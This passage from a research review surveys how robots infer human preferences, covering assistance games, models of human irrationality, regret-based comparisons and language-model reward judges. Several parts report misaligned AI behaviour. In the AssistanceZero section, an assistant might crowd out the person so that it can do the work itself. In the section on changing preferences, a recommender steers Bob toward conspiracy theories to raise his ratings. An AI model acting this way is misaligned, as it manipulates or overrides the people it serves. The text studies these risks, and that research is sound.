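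People don't always want more options. Someone who closes her bedroom door can reach fewer places, and a robot that values only her options would open it again. Even when more options would help, errors in the quick estimate occasionally led the robot to block the goal, which explains the 99% in the table.

Du and colleagues propose combining the methods. A robot could infer goals when it has a short, reliable list of candidates, and increase empowerment when it doesn't. In the failed trials, switching to empowerment would have moved the block off the goal. A designer can also lower c, but the robot would still have to infer something about the person's preferences to learn which doors should stay closed.

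### Too many goals to plan for

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impractical. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. But that decision-maker has to choose in advance which action the person will take under each possible goal. With 5 actions and 10 goals, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, ways to do this at every step.

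Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth while still finding the best solution. The person knows her goal, so a planner can work out her best action for one goal at a time. Their method can solve larger problems and allows for people who don't act perfectly rationally. But planning without seeing the full state remains hard in general, as Fisac and colleagues had pointed out.

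In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and guarantee the pair about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of the total reward that the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

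This limit applies to guarantees that cover every possible game. It doesn't determine how well an assistant can do at a particular task where people's goals, such as houses, follow familiar patterns.

### An assistant that builds houses

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. During training, both players earn a point when either places or removes a block correctly, and lose one when either makes a mistake.

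An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, barely helped. An assistant that doesn't know the plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the work itself.

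Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible moves. These simulations require information about what each move leads to and how good the result is, but in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of its actions.

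The assistant helped in two ways that nobody had programmed. When a player outlined a house, it dug out the foundation, which it could do while knowing little about the plan and nothing about the roof. It also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and saw the player break one block, it removed the others at that height.

Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. In simulation, where the researchers could run many more games, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated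 person's actions from 245 to 179.

The imitating assistant is a fairly weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 simulated games, but it had only nine recorded games of a human helper to imitate. They present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings, but did not compare the two directly. They argue that people could not sensibly rate an action as small as a single step to the left. The researchers also assigned participants houses to build, with a blueprint showing where every block should go, but few people who want help at home have such an exact plan.

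The assistant's success depended on the simulated person it trained with. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people and compared eight ways to model them. Real people finished 25% of a house in three minutes. Models that maximised reward finished about 80%, while models that only imitated the recordings finished about 10%. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest, at 26%, and generally produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with the reward maximisers did worst.

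## What goes wrong when the robot's model of the person is wrong?

Laidlaw and colleagues could tell which simulated builder was most like a real one because they had given the real builders a blueprint, so they knew what each person was trying to do. A robot in somebody's kitchen sees only what the person does, and has to work out from that both what the person wants and how well they go about getting it.

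Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes every bias and bad habit. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

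Suppose a user always carries the mug around the laptop. She may dislike passing over the laptop and plan well. She may also love passing over it but always pick the option she likes least, or have no preference and go around from habit. All three explanations predict the same path, so Bayes' theorem never changes the odds between them. The noisily rational formula can even describe the user who picks what she likes least. β and the reward appear in it only as a product, so β = −1 with the sign of every reward reversed gives the same probabilities as β = 1 with the original rewards.

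The degeneracy that Ng and Russell found is easier to deal with. If a person acts optimally, a robot can narrow down the reward function by watching them in many situations, such as desks with longer detours. That doesn't help here, because the perverse user would behave just like the sensible one on every desk.

Scientists usually deal with such absurd alternatives by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the perverse user is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, because the program needs only two extra minus signs. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is longer than a record of what they do, so choosing the simplest explanation leads to the wrong answer. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because program length depends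 on the programming language, and someone could design one in which the sensible description is the shortest. The result holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely.

A robot therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply. The designers of the robots in the earlier sections made several: that β is positive, that the reward depends on features the robot can measure, that the person chose from a known list of options, and that people compare trajectories by their total reward. Cui and colleagues instead supplied the true value of every event in their training game.

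The theorem doesn't show that these assumptions are bad. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this suggests that people share assumptions of this kind. But each assumption can fail, and the experiments below show some of the ways.

### People misjudge risk

The noisily rational model allows for mistakes, but it always makes the option with the best average outcome the most likely choice. If most people choose something else, changing β won't fix the prediction, and the closest fit is β = 0, which makes every option equally likely.

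Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested this at Stanford with choices under risk. They replaced the plain reward with one from cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both amounts and probabilities:

perceived gain = gain^α

perceived loss = −λ × loss^b

weight of a probability p = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When α and b are between 0 and 1, differences between large amounts seem smaller than they are. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count as larger than they are, and losses can have a separate γ. The robot puts the resulting values into the usual exponential formula.

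In the driving study, participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. If the late fine is $40 and the light turns red 5% of the time, driving on is the better choice because it costs only $25 on average (0.05 × $500). But with γ = 0.69, the 5% counts as about 11%, so driving on seems to cost about $56, which is more than the late fine.

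Thirty people answered these questions online. Kwon and colleagues varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), the time allowed (8 seconds or unlimited) and the information given. Some questions gave the chance directly, and others gave the record for previous cars (the light had turned red for 19 of 380). Most people stopped in every condition, even when driving on was better on average. When one option was far better than the other, they chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't simply careless.

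When the light rarely turned red, the risk-aware model came much closer than the other model to the actual proportions of people who stopped. When the light usually turned red, stopping was the best choice and the two models did equally well. However, the researchers seem to have fitted and scored both models on the same answers, which favours the model with more parameters. They acknowledge that this model could overfit when data are scarce.

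The second task gives better evidence because a robot had to act on its predictions. A person and a Fetch arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. If α = 0.5 and people don't distort probabilities, the stable tower feels worth √20, or 4.5, and the unstable one only 0.2 × √105, or 2.0. With β = 1, the model predicts that 92% of people will build the stable tower. Overweighting small probabilities would make the unstable tower more attractive, so people's caution in this task has to come from shrinking large gains.

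Fifty people answered an online version, and most chose the stable tower. Ten members of the Stanford community then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot using the noisily rational model and one with a robot using the risk-aware model. They built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted they would build the unstable one and often reached for the cup the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient, but their preference for working with it was just short of statistically significant.

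Kwon and colleagues did not compare their risk-aware robot with one that counted how often people built each tower. Such a robot would also have reached for the right cup, but would have had to start counting again if the points changed. The risk-aware robot also needed the points and the probabilities, which are rarely available in a home.

The cup study also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The researchers call the stable tower suboptimal because they assume that participants cared only about average points. Somebody who enjoys seeing a tower stand would make the same choice without misjudging anything. Whether caution is an error or a preference doesn't matter for predicting which cup a person will grab, but it would matter if the robot had to build a tower on the person's behalf. The robot would build the unstable tower if it treated caution as an error and the stable one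 if it treated caution as a preference.

### The robot lacks the feature that matters

In the desk example, suppose the user is worried about a stack of papers that the robot has no feature for. She pushes the arm on a detour around the papers, which makes the path 2 units longer but no farther from the laptop. Length is the only feature the robot measures that has changed, so the rule for learning from pushes attributes the push to length. With α = 1, the rule lowers the penalty on length from 1 to −1, and the robot then favors long paths on every desk.

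Bobu, Bajcsy and their co-authors at Berkeley addressed this problem in their 2018 paper on misspecified objective spaces. When a person pushes their robot, it estimates how well any reward function it can represent explains the push. If none explains it well, the robot learns little from it.

In a simplified calculation where each unit of length carries a penalty of 1, a person with β = 1 has a 0.12 probability of making a push that adds 2 units. A person with β = 0, whose pushes are unrelated to the robot's features, would make that push half the time. After three such pushes, a robot that started with even odds between β = 1 and β = 0 is about 99% sure that its features don't explain them. At β = 0 the pushes carry no information about the weights, so the robot leaves the weights unchanged.

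That prevents the harm but doesn't protect the papers. In later work, Bobu and colleagues had the robot learn the missing feature from the person. She guides the arm from directly above the papers, where the problem is worst, to a place where there is no problem. Each point along the way should score higher on the new feature than the points after it, so one movement gives many comparisons. A neural network can learn the feature from these comparisons, much as T-REX learns a reward from ranked clips. The robot then adds the feature to its reward function.

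A low estimate of β can come from an accidental bump into the arm or from a concern the robot doesn't know about, and the robot can't tell which. If it asked for a lesson after every bump, it would soon be a nuisance. The opposite error, failing to ask about an unknown concern, is harder to notice. If the papers lie right beside the laptop, pushing the mug away from the papers also moves it away from the laptop. The robot would explain the push with a laptop penalty, a form of the causal confusion described earlier, and would have no reason to ask.

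The check also misses cases where the robot is wrong about which options the person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If a stiff shoulder leaves a user only one path, for example, a laptop penalty also fits her behaviour.

### People don't just add up the reward

Preference queries and T-REX both assume that a person comparing two clips prefers the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argued in the Austin-led paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider where each clip starts and ends.

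Suppose a robot starts 4 steps from a goal and loses 1 point for every step until it gets there. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal and ends 1 step away. In the other it takes three steps in the wrong direction and ends 7 steps away. The robot loses 3 points in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost everyone would choose the first.

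Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is:

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

The best possible total from the start is −4. The first clip's regret is −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0, and the second's is −4 − (−3 − 7) = 6. For a difference of 6, the exponential formula gives a 99.8% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

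The two models can also make opposite predictions. In one of the paper's examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the car hits it. In another clip, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points by the end of its clip, so the usual model predicts that a person will prefer the first, where the car is about to crash.

The researchers tested both models on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two per step. After removing people who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average prediction loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model typically gave people's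 actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%, so regret is the better model but still predicts any single answer poorly.

With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the older model. With about 180 or more, reward functions from both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the older model's results. Without that batch, the older model produced policies worse than random driving.

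They also proved that, with unlimited data from people who follow the regret model, a program can find a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. The summed-reward model offers no such guarantee. For example, suppose someone can stay safe for 0 points or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the clip with more points will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a program can't learn from their answers whether to gamble.

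Adding a constant to every step's reward causes another problem. If each step is worth +1 instead of −1, the scores of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the robot will now avoid the goal forever to keep earning points.

The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and it requires the best achievable total for every reward function the program considers. Knox and colleagues could only approximate these totals. The choice of model matters less for complete runs, because the models make identical predictions when two runs start in the same place, have predictable results and both reach an end.

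*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but a program assumes they judge by total reward. The program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats this as the reward. If it learns these values exactly, the mistake does no harm, because the best actions score 0 and all others score less. But a small error could give some loop of actions a total score slightly above 0, and a program that maximises its total would repeat that loop forever.

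### Changing the people instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the model. They wanted to change how participants turned a reward function into answers, but not the reward function itself. As in the earlier study, they taught participants what everything in the delivery game was worth.

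In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. Each group had about 40 people, and their answers shifted significantly towards whichever measure they saw. This shows only that people can be influenced, since a robot would already need to know the reward function to display those numbers.

The second experiment trained ten people to calculate summed reward and ten to calculate regret. Each group's preferences fitted the model it had been taught significantly better than those of ten untrained people. The researchers then repeated the training with new groups and tested them in a different game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Fatigue may explain the difference, because the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less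 room to improve the fit, because untrained people's preferences already fitted the regret model more closely than trained people's fitted summed reward.

A third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version with random tunnels, a question designed to favour one model significantly shifted answers towards another. Designers therefore have to test how new wording affects people's answers.

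All of this took place in grid worlds with rewards the researchers set. If the preferences were someone's own, about a robot in their home, nobody could check whether the training had changed only their answers or also what they wanted.

### Drivers want a calmer car than their own

Even a perfect model of how people drive might not reveal how they want to be driven. As mentioned earlier, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found that people preferred a car that drove less aggressively than they did. They also mistook this style for their own, so many of them would presumably tell an engineer that the car should drive as they do.

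The preference for a calmer car has at least two possible explanations. People may drive more aggressively than they would like to, because they are in a hurry or have picked up bad habits. Or they may want different things as drivers and as passengers, perhaps because a passenger can't brake. In the first case, their driving contains errors that the car should correct. In the second, their driving is good evidence of what they want as drivers, but the car's model of their preferences lacks a feature for who is in control. Preference queries avoid the problem if people judge the clips as passengers, but someone watching a car from above on a screen may not judge it that way.

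### Preferences can move

The work described so far assumes that the person has one fixed reward function, even if it is hard to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 Berkeley paper by Carroll, Foote, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, drops that assumption. It extends the Markov decision process so that the person's state of mind can change, partly in response to what the system does. The same event can then be good by the person's present standards but bad by their earlier ones.

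Their main example is a recommender system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 and the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step. Showing conspiracy theories then earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

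Using only Bob's initial preferences doesn't reliably solve this. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and pull him back if he changes his mind. Serving initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

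Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay off, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system may lock in old preferences |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
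| The person's at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option left |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only option left |

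The last objective, which the researchers proposed themselves, is the most cautious. It permits influence only if every version of the person would accept the result. A tutor that teaches someone to read would probably pass, but the two versions of Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, so the system must not influence him.

The problem goes beyond the one Armstrong and Mindermann described, in which the robot cannot see the reward function. Even a system that knew all of Bob's reward functions exactly would have to decide which one to serve. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can apply to a case in which the influence seems welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is legitimate.

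These are toy examples without human participants, and most concern recommender systems and chatbots. Shaping what someone wants probably takes longer than the few minutes most robot experiments last. But Sadigh and colleagues' probing cars raised a small version of the problem, since testing a driver may change how that person drives.

### How much do small errors matter?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and a driving task. If the robot knew the bias, irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward easier to infer. In the desk example, a perfectly rational user goes around the laptop whether the penalty is 3 or 10, but a noisy user occasionally goes over it if the penalty is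 3 and almost never if it is 10, so the robot can learn more about the penalty from the noisy user.

When the robot instead assumed that everyone was noisily rational, with β = 10, its inferences got much worse. This mistake hurt the inferences far more than switching from one bias to another did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. The robot concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one.

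Those errors were large, but Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied small ones in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first proved that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a person can differ from the robot's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead the robot to a badly wrong reward function. To construct such a case, they changed the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot observed. Real people's errors are unlikely to line up with the data like that.

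Under a further assumption, the error has a limit:

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of a person's actions depends on the reward weights. If c = 2 and the model error is 0.1, the squared error in the weights is at most 0.1, so the weights are typically off by no more than about 0.32. Halving that limit requires reducing the model error to a quarter, because the model error limits the square of the error in the weights.

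The assumption, called log-concavity, is roughly that if raising the reward for chocolate has led someone to choose it over vanilla, raising it further won't turn them back to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this assumption. They warn that someone who relies on the limit when the assumption is false could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

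They also derived limits on the model error for particular biases, but these limits can be very loose. Suppose a person discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step and the robot assumes 0.99. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, the formula gives a limit of 720, which is too high to guarantee anything useful about the reward.

The experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip off course or cared too little about the future. The error in the learned reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the robot's model of them. The researchers then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the landing pad's position from these flights. Its estimate of the position steadily improved as the researchers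 moved the robot's model from a near-perfect pilot towards one trained to imitate the ten people.

This is a favourable test, because the robot had only one number to learn and its model moved directly towards the right answer. A researcher who adds prospect theory to a robot's model can't be sure that the change moves the model in the right direction. The analysis also assumes that the reward function has the right features, so it doesn't cover the stack of papers.

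More recent work tries to reduce the mismatch between the model and the person. Merker and colleagues (2026) gave each feature in the model its own β, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to choose more as the model assumes. In the training experiments, a better fit did not always come with a better reward function. In the delivery game, people trained in summed reward fitted the summed-reward model better than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their answers were worse. In the spaceship game, people trained in regret fitted the regret model no better than untrained people did, but the reward functions learned from their answers more often led to near-optimal behaviour.

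Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor result to the ambiguity of summed reward, since several reward functions can fit the answers equally well. Hong and colleagues had ruled out this ambiguity by assuming that the data always identify a single reward function. Each group had only ten people, so chance may also have affected the result.

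## Can a pretrained language or vision model fill in preferences that nobody stated?

A pretrained model can often supply the preferences that most people have, so a robot's owner doesn't need to teach them. It is much less reliable when the owner wants something unusual. The robots in the earlier sections started with no information about people beyond the features and formulas their designers wrote down. A language model learns from text, much of it about what people want and what annoys them, so it can predict that somebody won't want coffee carried over a laptop before anyone has demonstrated this. Vision-language models, which learn from images as well as text, can make similar guesses from a photograph or video. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a robot needs assumptions about people that observation can't supply, and text is a plausible source of those that most people share.

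In the desk example, the robot started with a probability of 0.5 that its user minded a mug passing over the laptop. If a language model sets the starting probability at 0.95 instead, this has the same effect as observing about two and a half trips around the laptop. But it slows the robot's learning if the user doesn't mind. After such a user carries the mug straight over the laptop once, the probability that the user minds falls to 0.14 for a robot that started at 0.5, but only to 0.76 for one that started at 0.95. A second trip over the laptop lowers the 0.76 to 0.34.

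That is a small drawback, but the calculation assumes that the robot treats the model's guess as a prior and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Most of the systems below don't keep explicit probabilities over a person's preferences, so evidence may not correct their first guess this quickly.

### Guessing a rule from a few examples

Bobu, who worked with Dragan at Berkeley, now leads a group at MIT. Its *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out which parts of a demonstration matter. A Franka arm has to deliver a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The robot represents the scene with 19 numbers for the positions of these things and the position and rotation of its own hand. With 19 numbers, many different reward functions fit the same few demonstrations. If the user also says "Stay away from the laptop", the language model can pick out the relevant numbers, and training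 then discourages the reward function from depending on the rest. When the user's words are vague, the demonstrations help interpret them.

This is another remedy for causal confusion, like the stated reasons in ReCouPLe. But if the language model leaves out something the person cares about, such as the stack of papers, the robot again misses the feature that matters.

*TidyBot* (2023) is an early example of a robot that learned a personal rule from a language model. The user gives a few examples of where things go. In one prompt, dried figs and macadamia nuts go in a plastic box, a protein bar goes on the shelf, and vinegar and peanut oil go on the middle rack. The language model summarises these placements as a general rule, which the robot applies to objects the user never mentioned. A sensible rule here would put walnuts in the plastic box, for example.

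A robot that learned a separate weight for each object would learn nothing about walnuts from examples with figs. A language model can connect the two, but it assumes the usual reason for grouping them. Suppose the user keeps the figs and macadamia nuts together because both are presents for a neighbour. The examples are the same, so the walnuts she bought for baking end up in the neighbour's box. Gemini's example with the fork and the plate was ambiguous in the same way. A pretrained model resolves this kind of ambiguity sooner by picking the more common explanation.

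*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) also does without the examples. The robot infers where things belong from how the user has arranged rooms before and from what is already in place, much as Shah and colleagues' robot learned from an unbroken vase. Its language model allows for objects with several acceptable places, so a cup on the draining board doesn't have to mean that all cups belong there. The researchers asked 108 people online to rate how well different methods' placements matched users' preferences. Such ratings are hard to interpret because someone judging another person's kitchen may rely on their own idea of tidiness.

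### Letting a model judge the attempts

A robot that learns by practising needs somebody to judge its attempts. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a vision-language model for this job. Bıyık and Bobu are among the authors. The training data consist of more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people doing tasks by hand. Nobody had to compare the recordings, because the researchers constructed the comparisons automatically:

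- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task.
- A recording of the task in the instruction beats a recording of some other task.
- A recording played forwards beats one with a stretch played backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its own work.

D-REX had also made its own rankings. In scenes the model had not trained on, a version that only estimated progress achieved a rank correlation of 0.31 (1 is a perfect order) when ordering failed, partial and successful attempts. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

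Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to score attempts by a real robot arm controlled by π0, a vision-language-action model. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction like "put the mug on the table" and outputs the robot's movements. At first, π0 succeeded at a simple task 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer scoring the attempts, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% when an earlier scoring model, RoboReward, was used. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

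*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Berkeley, compared its model with a human judge, which Liang and colleagues did not do in their test. The model scores recordings from 1 to 5. On 2,831 checked recordings, its scores were off by 0.67 points on average. GPT-5 mini was almost as accurate, at 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. A real WidowX arm then practised two tasks with different judges. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

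| Judge during practice | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward and a person differ by only two trials on the drawer task. The general-purpose models in this comparison date from 2025, so newer ones may well judge better.

These results concern success, though, and provide little evidence about taste. RoboReward gives 5 points when the final state meets every requirement in the instruction. A robot that put the mug in the right place after carrying it over the laptop could still score 5. Robometer's comparisons judge which recording does the task better. For these comparisons, the researchers reduced every recording to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a clue to quality, but this also hides how fast the robot moved.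 A person who wants slow handovers could not express that through such a judge. *VLP* (2025) likewise uses "preference" to mean how well a video matches the wording of a task.

An earlier Stanford method came closer to capturing personal preferences. In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the user described the desired behaviour once or gave a few examples of it. Throughout training, GPT-3 checked a program's behaviour against this prompt, and the method converted GPT-3's answers into rewards. In three tasks, the trained programs matched the users' objectives better than programs whose reward functions came from ordinary supervised learning. The user sets the standard, but a short description leaves gaps. The language model fills them with whatever is usual, and the user finds out how only after training.

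### Training a policy without a reward function

Comparisons can also train the policy itself. Two-stage methods like T-REX first learn a separate reward function and then run reinforcement learning, which is computationally difficult. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that skips both steps. Its co-authors include Sadigh from Stanford and Niekum and Knox from the Austin work.

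They start from Knox and colleagues' regret model. A clip's regret is the sum of the advantages of its actions with the sign reversed, where an action's advantage measures how good it is compared with following the best policy. Calculating advantages normally requires the reward function. But in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied, the best policy is itself noisily rational. It takes each action with probability exp(advantage ÷ α), where α sets the size of the bonus. Turning this around gives:

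advantage of an action = α × ln(probability that the best policy takes it)

The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the formula that T-REX also used for comparisons. Leaving out the discount for later steps, each clip's score becomes:

score = α × the sum of ln(policy's probability for each action in the clip)

Suppose each clip shows a single decision at the laptop and α = 1. A new policy goes around or over with probability 0.5 each. The formula gives a 0.5 chance that the person prefers the clip that goes around, and the loss, −ln P, is 0.69. If training raises the policy's probability of going around to 0.8, the predicted preference also rises to 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The same supervised learning calculation therefore fits the person's answers and improves the policy.

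This also avoids estimating the best achievable totals that the regret model otherwise requires. But it leaves no separate reward function to inspect, and no posterior over reward functions from which to calculate a bound like Bayesian REX's.

Suitable comparisons can be hard to collect on a physical robot. GRAPE, a method for training vision-language-action models on preferences, uses successful and failed trials that begin under the same conditions. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this is infeasible in the real world because someone would have to put every object back exactly where it was. It proposes learning from moments when a person steps in to help the robot. Like a push on the arm, an intervention shows that something was wrong without requiring a second trial.

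People may also give inconsistent answers when asked which of two recordings is better overall, because each can be better in a different way. For example, one robot might pick up a slice of toast with its bare gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and pick a winner on each. Their reward model takes the criterion's name as an input, so it can apply what it learns about "fast" to "efficient". In the toast task, people made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of recordings, about five per pair, using 41 different labels.

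On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. A user can later change the target score for a criterion without retraining the robot, but can't add a criterion that was missing from the policy's training. The pretrained model interprets the words and people supply the preferences, which seems safer than having the model infer the preferences too.

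### Correcting the robot in words

A few words can clarify what a person meant by a push. If someone says "lower" while pushing the robot's arm down, the robot has no reason to infer that they also wanted the cup tilted.

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) uses an upper policy that gives short commands in ordinary language and a lower policy that turns them into movements. When the robot makes a mistake, a person can say what it should do, and this correction replaces the upper policy's command. The corrections also serve as training data for the upper policy. On three long tasks with two arms, the system's success rate was 20% higher than the original policy's, with no supervision beyond the spoken corrections.

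The robot did not do much better with live corrections from a person than with the retrained upper policy alone. This suggests that the main obstacle was the lower policy, which could not carry out every instruction well.

*Hi Robot* (2025) used a vision-language model to choose a robot's next step, and tested this on one-armed, two-armed and mobile robots that cleared tables, made sandwiches and shopped for groceries. The model can respond to remarks like "that's not trash". This remark rules out the bin but doesn't specify where the object should go, so the model has to infer that from what it has learned about objects and people.

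It is also unclear how long the correction should last. An owner who corrects the robot about an old receipt may want to keep all receipts, or only that one. Bajcsy and colleagues left the same question open for pushes. A correction also comes after the robot has acted on the usual guess. That does little harm if the robot put the receipt in a bin, but a lot if it put the receipt through a shredder.

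### This person's preference or the usual one?

In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language-action models follow a preference that differs from their usual behaviour. They gave six models ordinary tasks in a simulator, with a preference added in words. Each run scored 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it satisfied the preference, and a failed task always scored 0. The table shows the results for π0.5, which did best overall.

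| Kind of preference | Example | Task completed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | – |
| How to move | Keep away from the stove | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| How to handle an object | Pick up the mug by its handle | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | Likes to protect table surfaces | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The paper also gives an overall satisfaction score of 37.9%. That is higher than the score in any of the three categories, so it can't be an average of them, and the category scores are a better guide. They show that the robot does nearly every job in its usual way and mostly fails to make the requested changes. User profiles were harder because they changed which object the robot should use, such as a coaster instead of the bare table.

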